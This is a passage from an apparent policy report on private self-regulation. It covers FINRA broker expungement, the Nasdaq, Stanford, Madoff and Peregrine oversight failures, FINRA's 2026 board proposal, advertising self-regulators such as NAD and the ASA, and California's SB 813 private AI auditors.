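Brokers who won expungement because of a lucky draw later averaged 0.31 more years with a new allegation than those who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. One likely reason is that FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely, and a deleted complaint no longer counts against them. But much of the increase in allegations came from later complaints that the brokers also got deleted, so some may have learned how to clear their records rather than treated customers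 worse.

A group of lawyers who represent investors counted 545 cases in 2018 in which a broker sought expungement by suing their own firm without naming the customer, up from 59 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process*. The firm in such a case may have little reason to argue for keeping the complaint. Arbitrators granted 81% of the requests in 2018. The same group later found another 700 successful requests, which erased 1,360 complaints in 15 months, according to Welsch's *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*.

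FINRA tightened the rules in October 2023, after these studies. In cases like these, three randomly chosen arbitrators must now all agree before they delete a complaint, and state regulators can take part in the hearing.

### Brokers who move to insurance

FINRA has two rules on brokers with bad records, which show both the strength and the limits of its power to exclude people. The first may require a firm to get FINRA's approval before hiring a broker with a recent criminal matter or at least two other serious incidents in five years. The second lets FINRA make firms with many such brokers set money aside for customers' claims. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson found that 4,062 brokers, about 0.6% of all brokers, met the definition of such a broker in 2018.

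Firms began dismissing these brokers before the rules took effect. After 2018, these brokers became significantly more likely to give up their FINRA registration than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year. Almost all the increase came from brokers who also held insurance licenses, and 98% of those who left were still registered to sell insurance when the researchers checked.

Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92% held licenses to sell annuities, so they could still sell products that customers often buy as retirement investments. In Texas, the one state with usable data, insurance sellers with a record of misconduct were about 12 times as likely to offend again as the average seller was to offend. Former brokers with clean records offended less than other sellers did. Brokers with serious misconduct were more likely to move into insurance in states whose insurance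 regulators had smaller budgets and imposed fewer fines.

The comparison with insurance also helps explain why supporters value FINRA, which spends more on each person it oversees. FINRA spent about $2,100 per registered person in 2025, although that includes the cost of monitoring the markets, while the average state insurance regulator had a budget of about $155 for each seller. But FINRA does not appear to impose formal discipline more often. It took 730 actions in 2024, or about one for every 860 registered people, while state insurance regulators act against somewhere between one in 100 and one in 1,000 sellers a year. These rates are only roughly comparable, because some state actions may concern minor matters and some FINRA actions were against firms.

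In *Protecting Investors From Misconduct*, FINRA calls its combination of examinations, disclosure and discipline effective. Researchers can test that claim because FINRA publishes a lot of information about individual brokers. By contrast, when Honigsberg and colleagues asked state insurance regulators for misconduct records, most declined, and many said the information was confidential or that they didn't track it.

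## Where did financial self-regulation fail, and who corrected it?

In the best-known failures of American financial self-regulation, the self-regulator seldom exposed the problem. Two economists revealed how Nasdaq dealers kept trading expensive, and the SEC then made the dealers' association reform. The SEC shut down Allen Stanford's investment fraud more than three years after SEC staff had warned FINRA's predecessor about it. Bernard Madoff confessed to his fraud, and the founder of Peregrine, a futures broker, confessed when a new electronic check was about to catch him.

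### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, policed brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers, known as market makers, offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. Investors paid the dealers the difference, called the spread.

In the early 1990s, dealers could quote most Nasdaq shares in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they used only even eighths, such as $20 1/4 and $20 1/2. The spread between their buying and selling prices on those shares therefore couldn't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

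In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers almost never used odd eighths in their quotes for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. NASD ran the system that displayed those quotes, so it could have done the same study.

The SEC's 1996 report on the affair found that NASD knew by 1990 of facts pointing to the practice but failed to investigate it properly. Dealers who offered better prices were sometimes harassed, and other dealers refused to trade with them.

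The SEC did not establish that the dealers had all agreed to fix prices. The Justice Department, which sued a group of them in July 1996, had found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. The SEC believed the practice hurt competition and investors whether or not anyone had explicitly colluded.

The investigation found other abuses. Some dealers told each other about their customers' orders. Some helped other dealers by displaying prices at which they didn't intend to trade, and some held back reports of their trades. Many failed to honor the prices they had quoted. NASD had rules against much of this, including rules requiring dealers to honor their quotes and report trades on time, but it didn't enforce them vigorously.

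NASD was stricter with people who annoyed the dealers. The SEC criticized it for focusing on policing an automatic system for small orders, which fast traders used to profit at dealers' expense. This looks more like capture than a staff shortage, since NASD found staff for the cases its dealers cared about.

The SEC also had reason to look sooner. In 1963 its staff studied the same kind of dealer market and found that dealers failed to honor their quotes, shared information about customers and blackballed other dealers. Member committees had set wide spreads. The staff warned that competition between dealers could be more apparent than real. Three decades later, outside researchers prompted the inquiry that led to reform.

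### What changed in 1996

The SEC censured NASD in August 1996 and ordered it to carry out a list of reforms. NASD neither admitted nor denied most of the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions*.

By then NASD had asked a committee led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its structure, and had begun to reorganize. The changes were real, though NASD (1996) described them generously when it credited both the committee and the SEC's investigation with making it "a very different, and stronger, organization".

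NASD put its regulatory work into a new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and left another subsidiary to run Nasdaq. This was meant to keep the people promoting the market from deciding how strictly to police its dealers. The separation was incomplete because NASD still owned both subsidiaries. It kept Nasdaq until 2006, and a year later it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

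The parent's board also got a majority of members from outside the industry. The two subsidiaries' boards were split equally between insiders and outsiders, and NASD applied the same balance to important committees, including the disciplinary committee. It added professional hearing officers to its disciplinary process and created an ombudsman.

NASD also committed $100 million over five years, on top of its 1995 spending, to surveillance and staff, because better governance alone would not have caught late trade reports. Part of the money went toward a more detailed record of orders and trades. NASD Regulation's board approved a 7% increase in staff, mostly for enforcement, examinations and market surveillance.

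### Five warnings about Stanford

FINRA's next major failure involved Stanford's brokerage and came under a board with a majority from outside the industry. The brokerage sold certificates of deposit that were issued by an offshore bank and paid steady, high returns. The SEC shut the program down in February 2009, when investors had about $7.2 billion in it. A jury convicted Stanford of fraud in 2012.

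FINRA's board asked four of its public members to find out what FINRA's examiners had missed. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that NASD had received credible warnings about the CDs from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, including an anonymous letter. The SEC's Fort Worth office sent the most detailed warning in July 2005. It took five pages to explain why the bank's stated investment strategy could not have produced such consistently high returns, and called the program a "possible fraudulent scheme".

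NASD's Dallas office opened an investigation but ended it early because staff doubted that an offshore bank's CDs counted as securities under federal law. The firm paid a $10,000 fine for breaking advertising rules. According to the SEC's letter, the firm's customers already held about $1.5 billion of the CDs in October 2004.

FINRA did not start investigating whether the CDs were a fraud until January 2008, two and a half years after the letter. The Dallas staff didn't send the letter to senior managers in Washington until December 2008. No procedure required staff to escalate large or serious cases. FINRA also had no single database of complaints and referrals about a firm, so nobody on its staff knew about all the warnings.

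Nothing in this account suggests that Stanford had influence over NASD as the Nasdaq dealers did. The examiners had the information but were unsure of their powers. More public members on the board could have helped only if somebody had told the board what the examiners knew. The SEC was slow too. It described the likely fraud in writing in 2005 but did not stop it until 2009.

### Twenty years of examining Madoff

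Madoff took investors' money, reported profits he had invented, and paid earlier clients with later clients' money. Bowsher and colleagues put the losses at $64 billion, though much of that was invented profit.

Regular examinations did not expose Madoff's fraud. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* reports that FINRA or NASD examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years. From 1997, a separate team also examined its trading every year. These examinations covered the brokerage, but the fraud took place in an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to regulate.

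Madoff worked to keep his advisory business separate from his brokerage. The advisory business had its own floor and bank accounts, and the firm told FINRA that it had no customer accounts. Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tipped off FINRA about Madoff, unlike in the Stanford case.

FINRA still had ways to find out about Madoff's advisory business. In 2006 the SEC made Madoff register as an investment adviser, and the firm described that business in a registration database. FINRA ran the database under a contract with the SEC, but its examiners had no direct access to the firm's entries. The examiners could have compared those entries with the firm's claim to have no customers.

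Examiners also saw large, regular payments from Madoff's brokerage to Cohmad Securities, a firm that Madoff partly owned and that brought in investors. In 2007 they noticed commissions from a London affiliate that later appeared to have been laundering money for the scheme. Bowsher and colleagues concluded that following up on these payments might have led FINRA to the fraud, but acknowledged that this was easier to see in hindsight.

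The review's most useful criticism was of FINRA's "virtual total reliance" on data from the firms it was examining. The review recommended checking some of that data with banks and independent auditors, and comparing a firm's filings with one another. It also called for a special fraud unit, better computer access for examiners and clearer rules for passing serious cases to senior managers. FINRA created an Office of Fraud Detection and Market Intelligence the same year. *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum* acknowledged shortcomings in the examination program.

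Bowsher and colleagues also recommended that Congress give FINRA authority over investment advisers, which would have closed the gap in its authority that Madoff exploited. But a bill to put many advisers under an SRO stalled in the House in 2012, so the gap remained.

The review was candid for an organization investigating itself, but it had limits. Its lawyers held 60 interviews, all with current FINRA staff, and because of pending court cases they got no information directly from the SEC or the firms. The board didn't ask the committee to comment on individual employees, so the report couldn't settle who was responsible.

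### Peregrine's forged bank statements

Checking with a firm's bank works only if the overseer actually reaches the bank. Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, was a member of the NFA, which examined it. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole customers' money for almost 20 years and hid the thefts with forged bank statements.

The NFA tried to confirm the balances by writing to the bank. But Wasendorf had rented a post office box and printed its address on the forged statements as the bank's. He collected the letters there, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed the form back. The auditors believed they had independent confirmation, although the firm they were checking had supplied the address.

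In 2012 the NFA began confirming balances directly with the banks by electronic means. Wasendorf attempted suicide that July and left a signed confession. Peregrine had claimed to hold about $220 million of customers' money in an account that contained about $5 million. A court sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

The NFA's own improvement helped to end this fraud, though many years late. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises the NFA, had also missed it. The NFA and the exchange operator CME Group later began collecting daily balances directly from the banks that hold customers' money. This serves much the same purpose as the unannounced rechecks of pollution auditors in Gujarat, because the figures no longer pass through the firm.

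### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA breaks the law if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce its own rules or federal securities law. The SEC can then open proceedings and impose sanctions, as it did in 1996 when it found that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed in this way and censured it. The SEC also routinely inspects FINRA's work, approves its rules and hears appeals.

Congress has doubted whether the SEC inspects enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to evaluate the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. The first audit, in 2012, found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's regulatory programs, such as its examinations, and had done little or nothing to oversee its governance and executive pay. The SEC's limited staff makes those choices understandable, but dealers' influence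 over governance was part of what went wrong at NASD.

### FINRA asks for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to end the public majority on its board. The SEC published notice of the request on November 10. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the new board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two.

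FINRA said in January 2026 that its board has 12 public seats, ten industry seats and one seat for the chief executive. The proposed figures below follow from the range that Bureaucracy Times reports for the public share of seats.

| | Present board | Smallest proposed board | Largest proposed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry seats | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Public seats | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
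| Total | 23 | 13 | 20 |
| Public share, leaving out the chief executive | 54.5% | 41.7% | 47.4% |

On the smallest board, the industry governors could outvote everyone else. On the largest, they would have half the votes, so they would need the vote of the chief executive or one public governor to win.

The industry could also hold majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

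FINRA argues that a smaller board would be more efficient, draw better on industry expertise and give firms of different sizes and business models more of a voice. It also argues that the reason for the old rule is gone because it no longer owns Nasdaq. It says the remaining safeguards include professional staff who control enforcement decisions, independent adjudication, internal audits and SEC oversight.

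The sale of Nasdaq fixed only part of the problem the SEC found in 1996. It removed the reason NASD, now FINRA, had to please the dealers who brought business to its market. But the SEC also found that dealers had too much influence over discipline and membership decisions, and firms can seek such influence whether or not their regulator owns a market.

Staff control of enforcement is a stronger argument, since governors who don't choose cases can't easily protect a particular firm. But they can still affect how strict FINRA is overall through its budget, rule proposals and choice of senior managers. The economic models of self-regulation described earlier assume that an SRO acts to make its members as well off as possible, and an industry majority would bring FINRA closer to that assumption.

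The effect of the board's public majority is hard to isolate because it was part of a 1996 package that also included new funding and a separate regulatory subsidiary. The Stanford and Madoff cases show that it couldn't make up for weak examinations. But neither failure came from a lack of industry expertise on the board, which weakens the case for removing the public majority.

The proposal was still before the SEC in late November 2026. FINRA is also applying for release from the part of the 1996 order that requires outside representation on the board and its committees, because that requirement would still apply if FINRA changed its bylaws.

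### Abolish them, limit them or keep them?

The case for abolishing financial SROs is mainly about accountability. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) summarizes an argument the newspaper had published a year earlier, which called these bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". According to that argument, they are opaque, answer to nobody and use powers that belong to government. Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy, who wrote the 2026 article, prefers to keep private expertise under a federal supervisor with real power to reject rules and review serious penalties.

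The NASD affair is the best evidence for abolishing self-regulation, because private officials used delegated power to benefit the dealers they oversaw. The SEC did correct them, but only after years of delay and outside pressure.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that SROs can be one part of a system but can't replace public oversight. The Stanford case fits this view fairly well. The private overseer had far more contact with the firm, but a public agency wrote the most detailed warning and eventually closed the scheme.

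Defenders of self-regulation reply that government examiners missed Madoff too. A review for the SEC's inspector general (SEC, 2009) found that SEC examiners never obtained trading data from an independent source to check the trades shown on clients' statements. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. They also closed examinations with important questions unanswered.

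The SEC's failure was in some ways worse than FINRA's. The SEC had authority over Madoff's advisory business, and it had received detailed complaints from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had worked out that the returns were impossible. Replacing FINRA with the SEC would therefore not have guaranteed a better result. But the SEC's failure is a weak excuse for FINRA's examinations, because both made the avoidable mistake of relying on records that Madoff supplied.

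## How well do advertising self-regulators handle complaints?

Advertising self-regulators usually get misleading advertisements changed without going to court. Anyone can see an advertisement, and somebody often has a reason to object to it, whereas privacy agents rarely receive a usable complaint. The complainant is usually a rival company in the United States and a member of the public in Britain. However, the penalties are weak, and a large advertiser can draw out a case for most of a year.

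### The American system

BBB National Programs runs the National Advertising Division (NAD) and two other advertising bodies. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) reviews advertising to children, and the National Advertising Review Board (NARB) hears appeals from NAD and CARU. Advertising organizations nominate NARB's members, who sit in panels of five. BBB National Programs describes their work as "independent industry peer review". An advertiser can always appeal a NAD decision, but a challenger has to ask permission to appeal.

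A challenger starts a standard case with a letter of up to 20 pages that lists the claims and explains why they are misleading, with any evidence attached. The case should then take four to six months, according to BBB National Programs' *Eligible Claims*. A fast track handles disputes about a single issue, and a complex track gives both sides more time and more room for argument.

The table shows the 2025 filing fees for National Partners, the companies that belong to BBB National Programs, as listed in Mondaq's *NAD Updates Filing Fees for 2025*.

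| Challenger's annual revenue | Fast track | Standard track | Complex track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $250 million | $12,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| $250 million to $5 billion | $33,600 | $29,600 | $42,400 |
| Over $5 billion | $42,400 | $38,400 | $63,200 |

Other companies pay more. The smallest pay $15,000 for a fast-track case instead of $12,000. Fees for large companies have also risen steeply. Partners paid $10,000 before February 2016, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016*. These sums matter little to a company that spends millions on a campaign, but they would deter almost any customer who felt misled.

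### Verizon's case against T-Mobile

A dispute between Verizon and T-Mobile shows each step of the process, including what happens when an advertiser is reluctant to comply. T-Mobile had advertised that families could save 20% by switching from Verizon. The figure depended on buying three lines and on counting the cost of optional streaming services as well as the phone plans. Verizon challenged the claim at NAD.

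T-Mobile changed its wording during the case to mention streaming. NAD decided in May 2025 that this wasn't enough, because customers would still think they could save 20% on the plan alone. It recommended that T-Mobile drop the claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue Certain Comparative Savings Claims*, 2025). T-Mobile appealed and lost that summer. It said it disagreed with the panel but would comply.

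Verizon soon complained that the revised advertisements conveyed the same message. NARB agreed in October, and T-Mobile again promised to comply. T-Mobile's next version offered savings of "up to 20%" and added the words "By getting built-in benefits they leave out". Verizon called the changes cosmetic and asked for a second compliance review. T-Mobile replied that it had acted in good faith and had already stopped running several of the advertisements. It also argued that its new claims were materially different and that NARB shouldn't treat them as a compliance matter.

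NARB rejected this in January 2026, eight months after NAD's decision. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026), NARB found that T-Mobile hadn't made a genuine attempt to comply and decided to refer the company to the FTC. T-Mobile then said it would ask NAD to reopen the case and consider new evidence. It is unclear from NARB's announcement whether the referral went ahead.

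By then T-Mobile had a new campaign, which promised savings of more than $1,000 a year. This time Verizon sued, filing its case on February 4 (Stempel 2026, *Verizon Wireless sues T-Mobile, alleges false advertising*, Reuters). A federal judge in Manhattan blocked the campaign on March 30, less than eight weeks later.

The judge's objections were close to NAD's. According to *Court enjoins T-Mobile’s “Save over $1000” campaign for comparing apples to oranges* (2026), a summary of the ruling, T-Mobile compared its own promotional price of $140 a month for three lines with Verizon's ordinary price of $195, although Verizon had a promotional price of $175. T-Mobile also added the cost of streaming bundles and satellite service to Verizon's side. Correcting those errors reduced the saving to $228.84 a year.

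The court worked faster than NAD and NARB, and T-Mobile had to obey its order. But a federal lawsuit costs far more than a filing fee, and the judge ruled on a comparison that NAD and NARB had already studied in an earlier form. *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the two companies had agreed to drop the New York case by mid-September 2026.

### What happened in other cases

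Few advertisers resist as long as T-Mobile did. NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Rivals brought 106 of them and NAD opened 34 from its own monitoring. Public interest groups brought three and consumers brought none.

| Outcome | Brought by rivals | NAD's monitoring | Public interest groups | Total |
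|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claims | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claims to be changed or dropped | 41 | 17 | 0 | 58 |
| Some claims supported, others to be changed or dropped | 19 | 7 | 2 | 28 |
| Closed administratively | 12 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Compliance review | 19 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Compliance review, then referral to government | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Referral to government | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
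| **Total** | **106** | **34** | **3** | **143** |

NAD assessed the claims in 92 cases, and in 86 of them (93%) it concluded that the advertiser had to change or drop at least some claims. By comparison, only three of the 278 complaints TRUSTe handled led to a change in somebody's data or account. This comparison makes NAD look slightly better than it should, because the table shows what NAD concluded, not what the advertiser did next. The T-Mobile case is among the 58.

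The success rate is high partly because the fee discourages weak challenges and partly because the advertiser has to prove its claims. NAD also has a financial reason to please challengers, since they pay the fees. This would make it too strict, whereas the usual worry about client fees is that they make an overseer too lenient. But many large companies appear on both sides. Procter & Gamble, for example, brought several cases in 2025 and defended several others, so it would gain little from a NAD that always sided with challengers.

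Five challenges by rival companies failed completely. Three of them came from GuruNanda, which disputed claims for Procter & Gamble's Crest toothpaste and whitening strips. NARB heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld NAD every time. This could be because NAD's decisions are sound or because NARB is reluctant to overrule NAD.

NAD referred 12 cases to government, about 8% of the total. Five of these came from compliance reviews, including one about the diaper brand Rascals. Rivals prompted 23 of the 24 compliance reviews in the table, so NAD relies on them both to find the original problem and to check that the advertiser has kept its promise. If a rival loses interest, a broken promise may go unnoticed.

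### What the FTC does with referrals

BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives its referrals priority. It also says that companies that refused to take part often return to NAD after an FTC lawyer calls, and that those that rejected NAD's advice often end up changing their advertisements. If so, a referral is useful even if the FTC never brings a case. But NAD's annual figures count referrals without showing how many led to a changed advertisement or an FTC investigation.

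The FTC has at least said it will keep accepting NAD's referrals. Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, told NAD's 2025 conference that the agency supported NAD's mission, according to *Inside NAD 2025*, a report by GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

### AT&T's lawsuit

AT&T tested NAD's authority over large companies in October 2025 by running an advertisement based on NAD's findings. In it, the actor Luke Wilson displays a mock tabloid that calls T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads". AT&T also said in a press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile 16 times in four years to correct its claims.

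Under NAD's rules, companies that take part in its cases agree not to use its decisions for promotion. The rule probably helps NAD get cooperation, since a company would have less reason to take part if a rival could advertise its defeats. The day after the campaign began, NAD publicly accused AT&T of breaking the rule and demanded that it withdraw the commercial and the press release.

AT&T sued BBB National Programs in a federal court in Texas six days later. AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) makes three main arguments:

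- The commercial didn't mention NAD or any of its decisions, and the press release only added up findings that NAD had already published.
- AT&T had never signed a contract to follow NAD's rules. If taking part in a case did bind it, the duty covered only that case, and AT&T hadn't been a party to several of the 16.
- A court order against a truthful advertisement would violate the First Amendment.

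AT&T also alleged that T-Mobile had kept misleading advertisements on the air for months by asking for extensions and delaying fixes, and that NAD had repeatedly failed to refer T-Mobile to the FTC. AT&T had an interest in saying so, but the Verizon case partly supports its claims, because NARB gave T-Mobile two compliance reviews before deciding on a referral. NAD does refer other companies, and made 12 referrals in 2025.

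On December 18, NAD withdrew its demand and accepted that the commercial didn't break its rules, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, so no court ruled on its arguments. A T-Mobile spokesperson said AT&T had threatened to bury a small nonprofit in "endless, expensive litigation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025).

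That may explain why NAD backed down, though NAD also had a weak case because it had published the findings itself. Either way, a large company defied a rule, sued, and got everything it wanted from NAD within eight weeks. But the rule was about publicity, and AT&T did not reject NAD's authority to judge whether AT&T's own advertisements were true. While the lawsuit was pending, AT&T agreed to obey a ruling against its offer of a free phone for "everyone", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends AT&T Modify "Learn How Everyone Gets iPhone 16 Pro on Us" Claim*.

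The lawsuit also gave T-Mobile a reason to stop cooperating. AT&T had challenged T-Mobile's claims about the capacity of its 5G network, but T-Mobile refused to take part because it didn't want to share confidential information with a competitor that denied being bound by NAD's rules. NAD said it would refer T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general, and report the claims to the platforms that carried them (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). A voluntary system depends on each company expecting the others to follow the rules, so when one company defies them, others can quickly do the same.

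The system survived, and by March 2026 T-Mobile was back before NARB, appealing NAD's decision in another case AT&T had brought. But the phone companies now also fight in court. In August 2026 AT&T sued T-Mobile over its advertising, and in September T-Mobile sued back.

### The British system

In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements in 2025, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. The great majority came from members of the public with no commercial interest in the outcome. The ASA also has a wider remit than NAD, covering harmful and offensive advertisements as well as misleading ones.

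The Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP), made up of industry bodies, write the rules, and the ASA's council decides whether an advertisement has broken them. The anonymous levy protects the ASA from pressure by individual advertisers but not from a decline in the industry's support. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, warned in the 2025 report that the industry and the online platforms "cannot take for granted their stake in their own regulation".

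The ASA had 22,383 advertisements changed or removed in 2025, a third fewer than the 33,903 that the law firm Gordons gives for 2024 in its summary, *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* lists only 197 changed or withdrawn advertisements for anything other than prescription medicines. This suggests that the totals depend heavily on mass removals of medicine advertisements, which can vary a lot from year to year. The fall therefore doesn't show that British advertisements improved by a third or that the ASA grew more lenient.

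The ASA no longer relies mainly on complaints. In 2012 it spent 67% of its regulatory resources on them and 5% on work it started itself. By the end of 2025 the figures were 38% and 45%. Its monitoring software collected nearly 60 million online advertisements that year and used AI to flag those that might break the rules. Staff then reviewed the flagged advertisements and decided what to do.

Monitoring lets the ASA estimate how common breaches are, which complaint counts can't do. One project collected about 50,000 posts by 390 British influencers on Instagram and TikTok. ASA staff checked a sample of the posts that looked like advertisements. In that sample, 57% were properly labeled, up from 35% in a 2021 study that covered only Instagram. Another 9% had unclear labels, and 34% had no label. Followers can't easily complain about an unlabeled advertisement because they may not know it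 is one.

A second project used language models to check nearly 6,000 online alcohol advertisements against all the alcohol rules. About 96% appeared to comply. But staff examined only the advertisements the software flagged, so any breach it missed would have counted as compliance. The project also found possible problems in 48% of the advertisements for alcohol-free drinks, often because the advertisement didn't state the alcohol content clearly.

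The ASA reports that it enforced 97% of its formal investigations in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year earlier. Public regulators with legal powers back the ASA, including the Gambling Commission and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The ASA also works with the Competition and Markets Authority on environmental claims. Its annual report names these agencies but doesn't include the number of advertisers the ASA referred to them, so it is hard to tell how much of the ASA's success depends on their powers.

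### Drug advertising

Drug promotion is harder for the public to police. British rules bar companies from advertising prescription medicines to the public, so lawful advertising goes mainly to doctors and other health workers. A patient given the wrong drug because of a misleading advertisement will probably never see the advertisement.

Britain and Sweden both leave much of the oversight of drug promotion to bodies run by the drug industry, and people often cite the two countries as successes. But few researchers had examined such systems in detail, according to Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015). For *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden*, they collected the two countries' complaints and rulings from 2004 to 2012.

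An earlier study, *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, describes the Swedish system and calls it a failure in its subtitle. Sweden's medicines agency has a legal duty to enforce the rules on drug marketing, but in effect it has passed the work to the industry's trade association. The association appoints a doctor to examine drug companies' information, either after a complaint or on the doctor's own initiative. A committee handles complaints from public authorities and can also take cases from the doctor. It consists of a chairperson, six industry representatives, three representatives of the public and two medical experts.

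In the Swedish system, an examiner can start an investigation without waiting for a complaint, which ought to help when patients can't see the advertising. But this power helps only if the examiner has the time and the will to use it, and the industry chooses both the examiner and the committee that judges breaches. The trade association appoints every committee member, though it must consult outside bodies about the public members and the medical experts.

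### What rivals notice, and what they leave alone

Complaints by competitors are an unusually good way to find misleading claims. A rival knows the product, can afford to test it, and loses sales if customers believe something false. It also needs to see only the claim, because the advertiser has to produce the evidence once NAD opens a case. How an AI developer builds and tests its models is much less visible to rivals than an advertisement is, a problem that a later section discusses.

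A competitor's complaint can serve the public even when its motive is selfish. In 2025 NAD closed nine cases that the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk had brought against pharmacies, clinics and other sellers of compounded versions of their weight-loss drugs. In eight, the advertiser had to change or drop claims, and NAD referred the ninth to government. The drug companies wanted to protect their sales, but their complaints also served customers, few of whom could have judged these medical claims themselves.

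Competitors have less reason to object to a practice the whole industry shares. In its September lawsuit, T-Mobile argued that AT&T used the same tactics it was complaining about. If every company skews its price comparisons in the same way, each may prefer not to complain. Rivals may also ignore new kinds of claims. In 2025, NAD opened 12 cases about influencers and four about artificial intelligence from its own monitoring. The AI claims it reviewed included those for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence. In one AI case, NAD found that the study behind a productivity claim had measured only how productive people felt.

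The number of complaints against a company also depends on how eager its rivals are to complain. T-Mobile responded to AT&T's commercial by saying that AT&T had filed most of the complaints that made T-Mobile the "most challenged" advertiser. T-Mobile still had a poor record, since NAD or NARB had recommended changes in all 16 cases AT&T counted. But a company with less determined rivals could make equally misleading claims and face far fewer challenges.

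Weak penalties matter most when advertisers profit from delay. A standard NAD case takes four to six months, and many campaigns end sooner than that. An advertiser that agrees to drop a claim after its campaign is over gives up very little and keeps any customers it gained. The system works best on companies that expect to face NAD again or want to avoid attention from the FTC.

The one fast sanction advertising bodies have is that television networks and online platforms may refuse to carry an advertisement. AT&T complained that several networks had paused its commercial within six days of NAD's letter, before any court had considered the dispute. NAD had no legal power over AT&T or the networks, but it got quick results because AT&T needed the networks to reach its customers and the networks were willing to act on the letter.

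## Which private overseers of AI developers have been proposed or created?

A September 2026 California law lets the state approve private AI auditors, but developers don't have to hire them and the auditors cannot punish anyone. Most national proposals go further and would create a body modeled on FINRA, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. The White House effort to create such a body had stalled by September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own, which would have no government oversight.

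### California's independent verification organizations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets California's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), recognizing their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. An IVO can be a company, a nonprofit, a university or a single person.

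The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for approval and the procedures for removal. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO. Each IVO must submit an annual report to the state, with the first due no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first report will be due in 2029 at the earliest.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so two IVOs could assess the same model in different ways. The agency must look at existing standards and convene working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

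Client fees will fund IVOs. Under the statute, an IVO may take payment from the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An IVO must also be free of the developer's control and must not depend on it for operations or management.

The ban on conditional payment stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year if it dislikes the findings. SB 813 does not require the random assignment or the rechecks that Gujarat's reformed pollution audits relied on.

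The agency's removal procedures must take account of six problems:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate records
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO that loses its designation loses less than a broker expelled from FINRA. SB 813 doesn't reserve any work for IVOs, so the organization could keep working as an auditor without the designation. How much the loss matters will depend on whether developers and their customers come to value the designation.

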